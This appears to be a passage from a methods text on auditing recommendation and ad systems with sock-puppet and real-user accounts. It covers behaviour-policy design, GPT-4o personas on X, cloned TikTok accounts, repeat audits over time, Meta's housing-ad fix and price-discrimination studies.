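Real recommendation systems mix in popular and recent items, so they probably drift less than this. The drift is only noise, because it favours male and female accounts equally often. But running the accounts for longer doesn't remove it, since each account's share has already settled, so the auditor needs more accounts. With 20 per group, the gap between the groups' averages would have a standard error of about 9 points.

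The loop distorts the results more when the two groups also behave differently. An auditor who wants realistic puppets might have the male accounts click mostly on engineering jobs and the female accounts mostly on administration jobs. The site would then show them different jobs even if it never used gender, and adding accounts would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion that gender caused the difference.

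### Keeping the behaviour policy fixed

The solution is to give both groups the same behaviour policy, the rule by which an account decides what to click, watch, like or follow. Morosini, Cen and colleagues define the quantity an auditor should then estimate in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*:

Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

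Here π is the behaviour policy, S is the signal the platform receives, and Y is the outcome, such as the number of well-paid jobs on a page. E is the average over many accounts. The formula compares accounts that send different signals but follow the same policy.

Many audits compare accounts that differ in both:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

The table shows how the two can differ on an imaginary job site. Each figure is the average number of well-paid jobs per page.

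| Declared gender | Clicks like a typical man | Clicks like a typical woman |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Female | 5.5 | 4.0 |

An auditor who compares male accounts that click like men with female accounts that click like women finds a gap of 2.0 jobs. If all the accounts click like men, the gap between declared genders is only 0.5, so the other 1.5 comes from the clicks. If all the accounts click like women, the gap is 1.0, so the effect of declared gender can depend on how the accounts click.

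The 2.0 is still meaningful, because it is the gap that men and women who behave in these ways would experience. But the auditor can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from the site's use of declared gender.

Accounts that follow the same fixed policy can also end up with different clicks. If the site shows the female accounts slightly fewer engineering jobs on the first day, they will have fewer to click on, and the feedback loop may widen the gap over the following weeks. The formula includes the whole gap in the effect of gender, which is reasonable because the declared gender caused the initial difference.

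### Fourteen personas on X

Morosini and colleagues tried this on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race and education sampled from population data, and one of the political types that the Pew Research Center uses to classify Americans. A language model, GPT-4o, received the persona's description and one post at a time, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

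The plan was to run 80 accounts per persona, 20 in each of four conditions. One group matched the persona, and each of the others changed one detail visible to X: the birth date, a display name suggesting a different gender, or the location of the IP address. GPT-4o's instructions were the same in all four conditions. An account could therefore have a woman's display name on X while GPT-4o still chose posts based on the description of a man.

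Of the 1,120 planned accounts, 826 passed X's verification, leaving about 15 per condition for each persona. Half of these accounts were active for 12 days or fewer. Judging by the logs, the policy stayed fixed in practice, as the accounts reacted to between 62.5% and 63.7% of posts in every condition.

Each account split its time between X's algorithmic feed, called For You, and the Following feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts. Toxic posts were 39% more common in For You, and right-leaning posts 23% more common. Left-leaning posts were about equally common in both.

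To test for differences by age, gender and location, the researchers took the share of a type of post in For You and subtracted its share in Following. They did this for six types: political, left-leaning, right-leaning, toxic and polarising posts, and posts by authors with many followers. Three traits and six types gave 18 effects, each averaged over all the personas. Two had p-values below 5%: accounts with an older age got more toxic posts, and accounts in more urban states got fewer polarising ones. Neither was significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender had no significant effect on any of the six types.

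This null result is fairly informative for some outcomes. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a male name on toxic posts runs from −0.7 to 0.5 percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The researchers got a different result when they estimated each persona's effects separately. Of the 252 effects (14 personas, three signals and six outcomes), 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each of the six outcomes, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero, and these results survived correction. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to demographic signals, but in different directions for different kinds of user.

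### Do the effects really cancel out?

If they are right, opposite effects cancel out in the averages, as they did for men and women in Kline and colleagues' hiring audit. For left-leaning posts, none of the three average effects was significant, but seven of the 42 effects for individual personas were. A better feed for one woman doesn't compensate another who gets a worse one because of her gender.

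But the evidence that X treats personas in opposite ways is weaker than it looks. The researchers changed gender from male to female for eight personas and from female to male for the other six, and measured each effect from that persona's own starting point. If X showed every apparent man more left-leaning posts, the measured effect would be negative for eight personas and positive for six, even though X treated all men alike. The age and location changes also varied in direction.

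The averages take direction into account and were close to zero, so a mixture of opposite effects remains a plausible explanation. The joint tests can't confirm it because they test whether all the effects are zero, not whether the effects differ between personas when direction is taken into account.

The count of 26 is also less surprising than it would be if the 252 effects were independent. All three comparisons for a persona use the same baseline group of about 15 accounts, so if those accounts happened to drift towards political posts, all three effects would shift together. The outcomes also overlap, since every right-leaning post is also a political one. A permutation test would account for both problems by reshuffling the four conditions among each persona's accounts many times and counting how often at least 26 effects came out significant.

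They also have an accidental noise baseline. One persona's location changed from one part of California to another, but the IP address provider selected addresses only by state. The signals X received should not have differed systematically between those two groups, so any gap in their results measures noise.

Subtracting the Following feed could hide some discrimination. When the accounts signed up, GPT-4o chose whom to follow from a list that X suggested. If X suggested different people to men and women, both feeds would differ by gender, and the subtraction might remove much of that difference.

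Morosini and colleagues call the persona-level analysis exploratory because they ran many tests on few accounts. They also note that all the accounts were new and that X may weigh profile details differently for established users. A birth date probably matters most when X has little other data about a user, so the effects would probably be smaller for people who have used X for years. A natural next step would be to run a few hundred new accounts for each of the two or three personas with the largest effects.

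### Copying an account's history

Auditors can also reduce drift by starting every account with the same history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to clone TikTok accounts. The method is to record the data that the TikTok app sends when an account watches or skips a video, alter it so that it seems to come from a new account, and resend it to TikTok. The new account then has the same viewing history without having watched anything.

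To check that this worked, they trained an account on cooking videos and made four clones of it. They then requested the next 200 videos for each account without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three fresh accounts did, so the personalisation had clearly carried over. With 200 videos per account, the check could have missed small differences.

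Kaplan and colleagues used the clones to test how well people can remove a topic from their feed. In one experiment with clones of a cooking account, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and under 5% for those that marked them "Not Interested".

The researchers then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some of the clones that had rejected a topic started watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 experiments when the clones had only skipped the videos, and in five when they had used the button. These counts are less reliable than they seem, because the significance test treated videos from the same account as independent.

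The same technique could make a discrimination audit much more precise. In the urn example, the long-run share of engineering jobs varies between fresh accounts with a standard deviation of 29 points. If the auditor instead clones an account that has already clicked on 100 jobs in each field, the standard deviation between clones is only 3.5 points, so the audit would need nearly 70 times fewer accounts for the same precision. The auditor could then change the declared gender on half the clones, and any gap between the two halves beyond the noise would be a response to that change.

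However, clones only show whether a site treats people with the same history differently, not whether it gave them different histories to begin with. If a site steers women towards administration in their first week and the feedback loop then reinforces this, comparing a man and a woman with the same history misses most of the effect.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used a simpler version of the same idea. Their puppets each watched 40 videos on one topic and then repeated a single action to get rid of it. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the homepage recommendations on the topic. But in the paper's survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know the button existed. The puppet results therefore show the button's effect for people who use it persistently, which is quite different from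 its effect across all YouTube users.

### Minors and adults on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, so platforms must treat users differently by age. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok complies. The Act's definition of an ad covers only content that a platform is paid to promote. It leaves out videos in which influencers advertise a product for a brand, or brands promote themselves, unless TikTok is paid to promote them.

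The researchers created pairs of accounts in Germany. In each pair, one account had a declared age of 16 or 17 and the other had a declared age of 20 or 21, but both had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The researchers used a language model to judge from each video's description whether the video matched that interest. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it. After a day of training, the accounts ran for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025.

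TikTok kept showing the two politics accounts videos on narrow topics, including AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics. The ad-classification software performed poorly on these videos, so the researchers dropped both accounts. The other six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. In the table, "formal" ads are ads TikTok was paid to show, and "creator" ads are promotional videos from influencers and brands, most of them unlabelled.

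| Account | Videos | Formal ads | Creator ads | Creator ads matching the interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 651 | 21 | 148 | 92% |
| Beauty, adult | 1,088 | 6 | 240 | 64% |
| Fitness, minor | 876 | 0 | 45 | 89% |
| Fitness, adult | 2,341 | 301 | 233 | 92% |
| Gaming, minor | 868 | 7 | 44 | 93% |
| Gaming, adult | 1,271 | 208 | 93 | 88% |

Formal ads made up about 1% of the videos shown to minors and 11% of those shown to adults, and the few that minors saw did not consistently match their interests. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the Act as written. Creator ads, however, did match minors' interests. For example, 92% of those shown to the minor interested in beauty were about beauty, compared with 6% of those shown to the other two minors. The researchers call this 86-point difference a profiling effect, and report that such effects for minors were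 five to eight times as large as those for formal ads shown to adults.

The age comparison uses only one account per cell. If a coin toss had decided which account in each pair was the minor, there would be eight possible assignments, and two of them give a gap in formal ads at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.25. A result of 301 against 0 is hard to attribute to chance, but the adult beauty account got only six formal ads in 1,088 videos, so adult accounts evidently vary a great deal. The minor in that pair got more formal ads than the adult. Ten pairs per interest would have made the case for compliance much stronger.

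The profiling effect for creator ads is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a response to behaviour. An account that likes every beauty video gets a feed full of beauty videos, and the ads in beauty videos are mostly for beauty products. TikTok could produce this pattern without distinguishing ads from other videos. To test whether TikTok targets advertising in particular, an auditor would have to compare the creator ads with the ordinary videos in the same feeds.

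The policy argument holds without that, since a 16-year-old receives a stream of ads tailored to her interests either way. But the adults' creator ads also closely matched their interests, so the audit gives little reason to think that TikTok singles out minors for this. It suggests that TikTok uses age to decide who gets formal ads, but not to protect minors from personalised creator ads.

### Do scripted accounts exaggerate?

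A fixed policy gives a sound causal result for accounts that follow that policy, but real people may behave differently. The best evidence on how much this difference matters comes from research on whether YouTube leads people to extreme political videos.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 puppets for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with the same political slant, then repeatedly followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation. The share of recommendations from channels that other researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Over the whole trail, 36% of the puppets encountered at least one such recommendation.

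Small risks add up over a long trail, which can help explain the gap between 2.5% and 36%. If each recommendation had an independent 2% chance of being problematic, an account that received 20 recommendations would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one problematic one.

The political slant of the videos hardly changed. On a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right), the most right-wing puppets moved from 0.77 to 0.79. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version more fairly describes the shift as small.

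Studies of real viewers found less cause for concern about recommendations. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Among people who didn't already subscribe to "alternative" or extremist channels, only 3% watched a video from one because YouTube recommended it. A small group did most of the viewing of these channels, often as subscribers or through links on other sites.

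The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that puppets exaggerate the problem twelvefold. Haroon and colleagues counted recommendations that appeared, while Chen and colleagues counted videos that people went on to watch. The lists of channels also differed, and Chen and colleagues' 3% leaves out subscribers. Still, two features of the puppets' behaviour probably inflated their numbers. They watched only political videos of one slant during training, and they never turned down a recommendation. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

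*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. It used the viewing histories of 125 people from a large US panel, deliberately including many who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

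The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that replayed the person's own choices. The gap was small for people who watched centrist videos and large for those who watched the most far-right ones. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to a moderate person's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

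Scripted accounts can understate or overstate how much partisan material people see. A script that only follows recommendations understates it for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, because it never searches for a favourite channel or follows a link from another site. A puppet trained on 100 political videos will probably overstate it for people with little interest in politics.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues go further and conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this. YouTube was already recommending videos while each person built up their real history, and they may have clicked on some, so that history doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the study would count it as their own preference. The result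 is better read as evidence that, in early 2023, people who watched far-right videos would have seen fewer of them by blindly following YouTube's suggestions.

The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. These limitations could change the size of the result but seem unlikely to reverse it.

Discrimination auditors could borrow the replay method by replaying each real job seeker's click history through a male and a female account and comparing the jobs shown to each. Both accounts would then have a history that a real person produced. But a replay can't adapt to what the site shows. If the site stopped showing the female account engineering jobs, the replay would still open the ones in the original history, interrupting the feedback loop that might have made things worse for a real woman.

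### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Language models react to what a platform shows them, but not necessarily as people would. Few people use X the way GPT-4o did in the X audit. It opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and ignored 37%, and it followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. It was instructed to react to at least one post in five, and it reacted to more than three in five. It also judged each post without any memory of the earlier ones, so seeing many posts on a subject could not make it less likely to react to the next.

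Morosini and colleagues respond that GPT-4o's behaviour only has to be the same in every condition and realistic enough for X to personalise the feed. It doesn't have to imitate a person faithfully. If GPT-4o reads replies too often, it does so equally whether the account looks like a man's or a woman's, so the bias cancels when the researchers subtract one group's results from the other's. They accept that the bias could affect the size of the differences between the For You and Following feeds.

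This defends the causal claim well. If the feeds of accounts with male and female names differ by more than chance, X is responding to the names, however oddly GPT-4o behaves. But the bias cancels only if it adds the same amount to both groups. In the imaginary job site above, declared gender made a difference of 0.5 jobs for accounts that clicked like men and 1.0 for accounts that clicked like women. An auditor who used an unrealistic policy would measure the effect correctly for that policy, but the effect on real users might be very different.

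Morosini and colleagues' main finding adds to this worry, because they argue that X's response to age, gender and location depends on the persona. If that response differs between progressive and conservative personas, it may well differ between a person and GPT-4o.

Auditors can test how much this matters by repeating the experiment with other policies. They could give the same personas to a different language model, use a simple script that likes one post in 20, and replay some real users' histories. If the gender effect was about the same each time, they could reasonably expect a similar effect for real people.

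## How long an audit's findings stay true

When Datta and colleagues repeated their AdFisher gender experiment after two months, the executive coaching ads had almost disappeared. The coaching service may have cut its budget, so the drop doesn't show that Google had changed how it treated gender.

Four things can change between one audit and the next. Engineers can alter the algorithm. Employers, advertisers and video makers can add or remove content. Users change too, and if a platform trains its system on their clicks, its results can shift without anyone changing the code. The platform can also redesign its interface, including the pages the auditor's software reads and the buttons it clicks.

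Suppose a job site lists 20 jobs per page. In January, an audit finds six well-paid jobs on the average man's page and four on the average woman's. In June, a second audit finds three and two. Any of these could be the reason:

- Engineers changed the ranking so that well-paid jobs appear half as often for everyone.
- Employers are advertising half as many well-paid jobs.
- Users have been clicking on fewer well-paid jobs, and the site has learned to show fewer.
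- The site now loads each page in two halves, and the auditor's script saves only the first.

In each case the gap falls from two jobs to one, although men still get 50% more well-paid jobs than women. The counts are the same under all four explanations, so the auditor needs other evidence to choose between them. Blocking protects an audit from changes between batches, but it doesn't help here because the first audit took place entirely in January and the second entirely in June.

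### Repeating the TikTok audits

In early 2025, Matej Mosnar, Adam Skurla and colleagues repeated two sock-puppet audits of TikTok's For You feed for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. Boeker and Urman had done one more than three years earlier, and Vombatkere and colleagues had done the other. Both original audits had found that following creators influenced the feed more than liking videos or watching them for longer.

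The replication took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, including a description of its database, and Vombatkere and colleagues' link led to an inaccessible repository. The papers didn't always say how long an account should watch each video. In some of the original tests, accounts watched a smaller share of each video they were meant to be interested in than of other videos, which could have trained TikTok's algorithm on the wrong preference.

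TikTok had also changed since the earlier audits. About one video in four was now an ad and one in 20 was a livestream, far more than before. The code behind its web pages differed between countries and changed several times during the study. The method had to change too, because Boeker and Urman's accounts had simulated an interest in a sports event held the year of their audit. Mosnar and colleagues chose new interests, such as food, games and pets.

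Each test ran new accounts in pairs, with a control and a treated account running at the same time. Most tests used one pair, and four used two pairs. Every account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Depending on the test, the treated account watched some videos for longer, liked videos, followed creators or connected from another country.

The researchers first compared two accounts that had behaved identically. The hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's audit. A drop like this would make it risky to reuse an old noise baseline. If a male and a female account's feeds are 12% similar today, an auditor using the 35% baseline would infer a large gender effect that disappears under the 10% baseline.

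It is unclear how much the similarity fell. Control accounts were 11% similar on average across all the tests with the same set-up, but the paper's comparison between countries gives a range of 25% to 38% for American control accounts that also behaved identically. Based on the higher figures, the similarity may have changed little.

### Did watching really overtake following?

Mosnar and colleagues conclude that watching had replaced following as the strongest influence on the feed, because the control and treated accounts' hashtags grew less similar only in the watching tests. Similarity fell by 2.1 percentage points when the treated account watched random videos for longer, and by 1.4 points when it chose videos by topic. Similarity rose by 9 points when the treated account liked random videos.

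Their other measure, the change in the average number of views per video, gave a different answer. TikTok tends to show a new account popular videos and then move to niche ones as it learns the user's tastes, so a fall in the average can indicate personalisation. The table compares the first 125 videos with the last 125.

| What the treated account did | Change in views, control | Change in views, treated |
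|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked videos on chosen topics or by chosen creators | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos on chosen topics for longer | −64% | −70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had by far the largest effect, and watching random videos for longer seemed to reduce personalisation. But the measure is extremely noisy. The control accounts in the first two rows all followed the same instructions, yet their views fell by 18% in one row and 66% in the other. That difference is about as large as the apparent effect of random likes and follows.

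The researchers later found a more serious problem when they requested the data held on their own accounts, as European data protection law allows. The watch histories were almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only on the website had the same gap, while actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected.

TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received many of the likes and follows. In that case, the audit compared one treatment that reached the algorithm with two that didn't, and following creators may still affect what app users are recommended as much as it did before. Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their comparison. If the website did record follows during the earlier audits, a change in the interface could explain the new result even if TikTok still weighs follows the same way.

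TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. It flagged the German account as suspicious before the account had finished its four sessions, which may be why that account's feed resembled the American feeds more than the other foreign accounts' feeds did.

At least one earlier finding held up. About 36% of the videos matched the interests of accounts that watched or liked videos by topic, which is within the 30–50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues reported.

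### Two rounds on YouTube

YouTube had promised to reduce the spread of harmful conspiracy theories. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) repeated part of a mid-2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues to see whether the situation had improved.

In March 2021, the researchers' accounts watched 40 videos promoting one of five conspiracy theories and saved YouTube's search results and recommendations. The researchers scored each result 1 if it promoted the theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores, giving more weight to results near the top of a search page.

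The average scores changed little, from −0.46 to −0.42 for search results and from −0.07 to −0.04 for recommendations, and neither change was statistically significant. Scores for some individual topics changed much more.

| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
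| Flat earth | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Moon landing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Vaccines | −0.80 | −0.63 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Only three of these changes were significant: both vaccine scores got worse, and recommendations about the moon landing improved.

The results point to several changes in content. Searches about chemtrails now returned a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. One busy channel had posted more flat-earth videos. The pandemic had probably led to many new vaccine videos, and the share of neutral videos in vaccine searches rose from 12% to 35%. Tomlein and colleagues suspect that content caused most of the changes in the scores, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of changes YouTube had made. If YouTube did improve its algorithm, the new vaccine videos may have hidden the benefit.

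The repeat audit used the same five topics and scoring scheme as Hussein and colleagues, and all their starting videos that were still available. But it used twice as many starting videos and ran each topic ten times instead of once. In a trial, accounts with identical settings shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so a single run in 2019 could easily have been unusual.

The people scoring the videos had changed too. When Tomlein and colleagues rescored the 2019 starting videos, their agreement with the original scores was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement within their own team was 0.82. A small change in the average score could therefore come from stricter or more lenient scoring.

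### Designs that narrow down the cause

Auditors can rule out some of these explanations if they plan for a repeat from the start. The simplest precaution is to archive both the final score and the raw results, including each item's text, position and time. A later team can then rescore the old results by its own rules, so differences in scoring don't affect the comparison.

Saving only links isn't enough, because the content can disappear. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2022), an extended report on the YouTube audit, found that 64 of 449 videos promoting misinformation were gone a year later. Archived results also don't show what else the platform could have displayed. An auditor of a job site should regularly save a sample of all the jobs on offer, which would reveal, for example, whether employers had halved their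 well-paid vacancies.

An auditor can also test a fixed set of items. If 500 job ads are live during both audits, the auditor can compare how highly the site ranks those ads for men and women each time. A change in the ranking gap is then unlikely to be due to a different mix of jobs, though new ads can still affect where the old ones appear. This works less well for videos, because they gain views and lose novelty as they age, and the ones that stay online may be unusual. The auditor also can't tell whether engineers made a change or the system learned it from its users.

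Auditors can also keep some reference accounts that receive no treatment and have the same settings and behaviour policy in every round. These accounts show how noisy the results are in each round and how much results have shifted for everyone. Old reference accounts build up a history, so each round should also include new ones. When a redesign forces auditors to rewrite their software, they can run the old and new versions side by side on matched reference accounts while both still work, and attribute any difference beyond the noise to the software.

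Two rounds can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual. Suppose monthly audits of the job site find that men see 2.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5 more well-paid jobs than women, and the site announces a fix after the third audit. The gap shrinks by 0.3 jobs every month, including before the announcement. Comparing only the average gap before the announcement (1.7 jobs) with the average after it (0.8) would hide this trend and make the fix look successful. Several rounds on each side of the announcement make the trend visible, although even a sudden drop could be due to something else that happened that month.

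### Automatic labelling

Frequent audit rounds produce more results than people can label by hand. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts that came across more than 80,000 different videos. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to label each video's topic and stance from its description and audio transcript. On a hand-labelled test set, the model got the topic right 95–98% of the time and the stance 90–100%.

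The researchers found the test videos through simple searches, such as "proof earth is flat", so they were probably easier to label than videos in a real feed. Accuracy can also vary between classifiers. Earlier software that Srba and colleagues trained to sort YouTube videos into promoting, debunking and neutral was right 82% of the time.

An accurate labeller can become less accurate over time. Suppose software recognises 90% of well-paid jobs in January but only 60% in June, because more employers have started quoting pay by the hour. If men's pages contain six well-paid jobs and women's pages contain four in both months, the measured gap falls from 1.8 jobs to 1.2, although the real gap is still two. Auditors should check a new sample by hand in every round to catch this. If they replace the labeller, they should also run the new one on the archived results.

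Running an audit in rounds only helps if the design stays the same. Pecher and colleagues ran most of their accounts in September 2025. Accounts set up to favor one side of US politics got mostly videos from that side, and TikTok seemed to treat left and right alike. In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that watched videos from both sides. These got far more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days.

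Both the date and the accounts' behaviour had changed, so either could have caused the difference. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the news at the time may explain part of the imbalance, and that an audit would have to run for months to establish a long-term trend. Some audits around the 2024 election had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos.

### When a platform says it has fixed the problem

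In July 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one of its TikTok accounts had lingered on videos about sadness and depression. After 224 videos, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about depression. That December, TikTok announced that it was adjusting its recommendations to make them more varied.

Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, repeated the test in late November 2021, shortly before the announcement. TikTok showed the new account only two videos about depression in nearly six hours. Aarne took this as strong evidence that TikTok had already changed its system in response to the newspaper.

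That may be right, but the repeat was a single run, on the website, through a connection in Atlanta instead of Kentucky. The account wasn't logged in, because TikTok required an American phone number. Aarne also ran accounts in Finland with interests such as cooking, politics and frisbee golf, and none of them got a clearly personalised feed. TikTok may have greatly reduced personalisation for everyone, or it may not have registered what these accounts were doing. Having a person show an obvious interest on the same website would have helped distinguish these explanations.

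An auditor can run a much better test if they can switch the fix on and off. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It now adjusts its bids so that the people who see an ad match the eligible audience in gender and estimated race. The system takes effect when an advertiser labels an ad as a housing ad.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the housing label in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of ads for things like golf and a hair product, with only one ad in each pair labelled as housing. Both ads in a pair ran for 24 hours with the same budget, on separate audiences with the same mix of people. In the race tests, all 18 unlabelled ads missed the target mix by more than 10 percentage points, while all 18 labelled ads came within 10 points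 of it, 15 of them within five.

The researchers had to estimate Meta's target by averaging the labelled ads' own results, so those ads would have looked close to the target on average whatever the target was. The hair product ad is better evidence. When they labelled it as housing, its audience was 43–44% Black in all three runs, compared with 60–65% without the label.

Meta has said it also uses the system for job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't require. When the researchers gave the hair product ad either of those labels, its audience was 55–60% Black, close to the result with no label. An auditor who had checked only housing ads might have assumed the fix worked equally well for job ads.

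The fix also reduced the ads' reach. Across all the pairs, ads with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people on average. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Auditors who report that a gap has closed should therefore also report how much each group receives, since a platform can close a gap by giving the better-off group less.

The official check on the settlement doesn't cover this. A reviewer recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies, without running test ads or receiving any data on costs. The rules also let 19% of the larger housing ads miss the 10-point race target. Imana and colleagues calculated that if the exempt ads were always the ones shown most, they would account for 79% of all the times an ad appeared. They based this on political ads because they had no such data for housing.

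Auditors can't turn most fixes on and off, so they have to compare results from before and after. A common mistake is to conclude that a gap has closed because it is no longer statistically significant. Suppose the job site's gap was 2.0 well-paid jobs before the fix, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 3.0, and 0.9 afterwards, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.9. Only the first gap is significant, but the interval for the fall of 1.1 jobs runs from about −0.3 to 2.5, so auditors can't conclude from these results that the gap even shrank.

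Auditors can make a stronger comparison when a site introduces a fix in some places before others. If the gap falls from 2.0 jobs to 0.5 in a country with the fix, and from 2.0 to 1.5 in one without it, the fix probably accounts for about one job of the 1.5-job drop. This estimate assumes that the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. The auditor can partly check that assumption if several earlier rounds covered both.

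## Audits with the accounts of real people

Sock puppets have short, artificial histories, while a real account may hold years of searches, purchases and clicks. Auditors have to recruit people with such accounts to find out what they receive. Auditors can ask participants to run a set list of searches, to do the same thing at the same time, or to share records of their ordinary use.

### The same searches on real accounts

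Early crowdsourced audits let participants choose what to test. Mikians and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting products that a shop might be pricing differently for different people. In a three-month trial, the researchers found price variations on both well-known and obscure sites. This method works well for finding suspicious products, but it can't show how common they are, because people report the ones that already look odd.

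A year later, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, gave everyone the same searches. They paid 300 Americans a dollar each through Mechanical Turk. A hundred of them searched general retailers, a hundred searched for hotels and a hundred for rental cars. It worked like this:

1. The participant set their browser to send its traffic with the shopping sites through the researchers' server in Boston.
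2. A web page ran 20 searches on each site in the participant's own browser, so the site received the participant's cookies.
3. Each time, the server sent the same search twice more at the same moment, from browsers with no cookies.
4. The researchers compared the two cookie-free pages to measure the noise, then compared one of them with the participant's page.

On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had a different price for participants than in the cookie-free browsers. The share was higher on Home Depot, Sears and several travel sites. Where prices differed, participants' prices were higher on average, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One hotel cost $565 in both cookie-free browsers and $633 in the participant's browser.

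Depending on the site, between 2% and 12% of the participants got different prices often enough to stand out, many of them on several sites. The researchers ruled out browser and operating system as the cause, but couldn't find out what these people had in common. The survey was about participants' accounts and purchases on each site, so the results can't show whether women or Black shoppers paid more. Sending every search through Boston reduced the noise by hiding the participants' locations, but it also removed one way a shop could charge some neighbourhoods, and therefore some racial groups, more than others.

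To look for causes, Hannak and colleagues switched to fake accounts and changed one feature at a time.

| Site | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Logging in | About 5% of hotels had a different price, $12 lower on average |
| Travelocity | Browsing on an iPhone or iPad | About 5% of hotels were roughly $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Browsing on a phone | More expensive products near the top; on Android, about 6% of prices differed, by an average of 41 cents |
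| Priceline | Having clicked on or booked cheap hotels | A different order, unrelated to price |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | None (random groups) | Some groups saw more expensive hotels near the top |

The experiments with fake accounts don't explain why the real participants paid more. Logging in lowered prices, as did using an iPhone, but no participant had used a phone. The fake accounts produced no price differences on rental cars, although real participants had seen some there. Expedia's staff told the researchers that the company didn't practise price discrimination on rental cars, and they couldn't explain the differences either. The differences probably depended on something in the participants' histories that the researchers hadn't thought to imitate in the fake accounts.

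Expedia assigned each browser to one of three groups according to its cookie and showed each group largely different hotels. A browser that deleted its cookies after every search moved from group to group, landing in the largest one 62% of the time. Expedia confirmed that it tested users this way. Comparing two shoppers can therefore mislead, because even neighbours could have seen very different hotels for weeks through random assignment.

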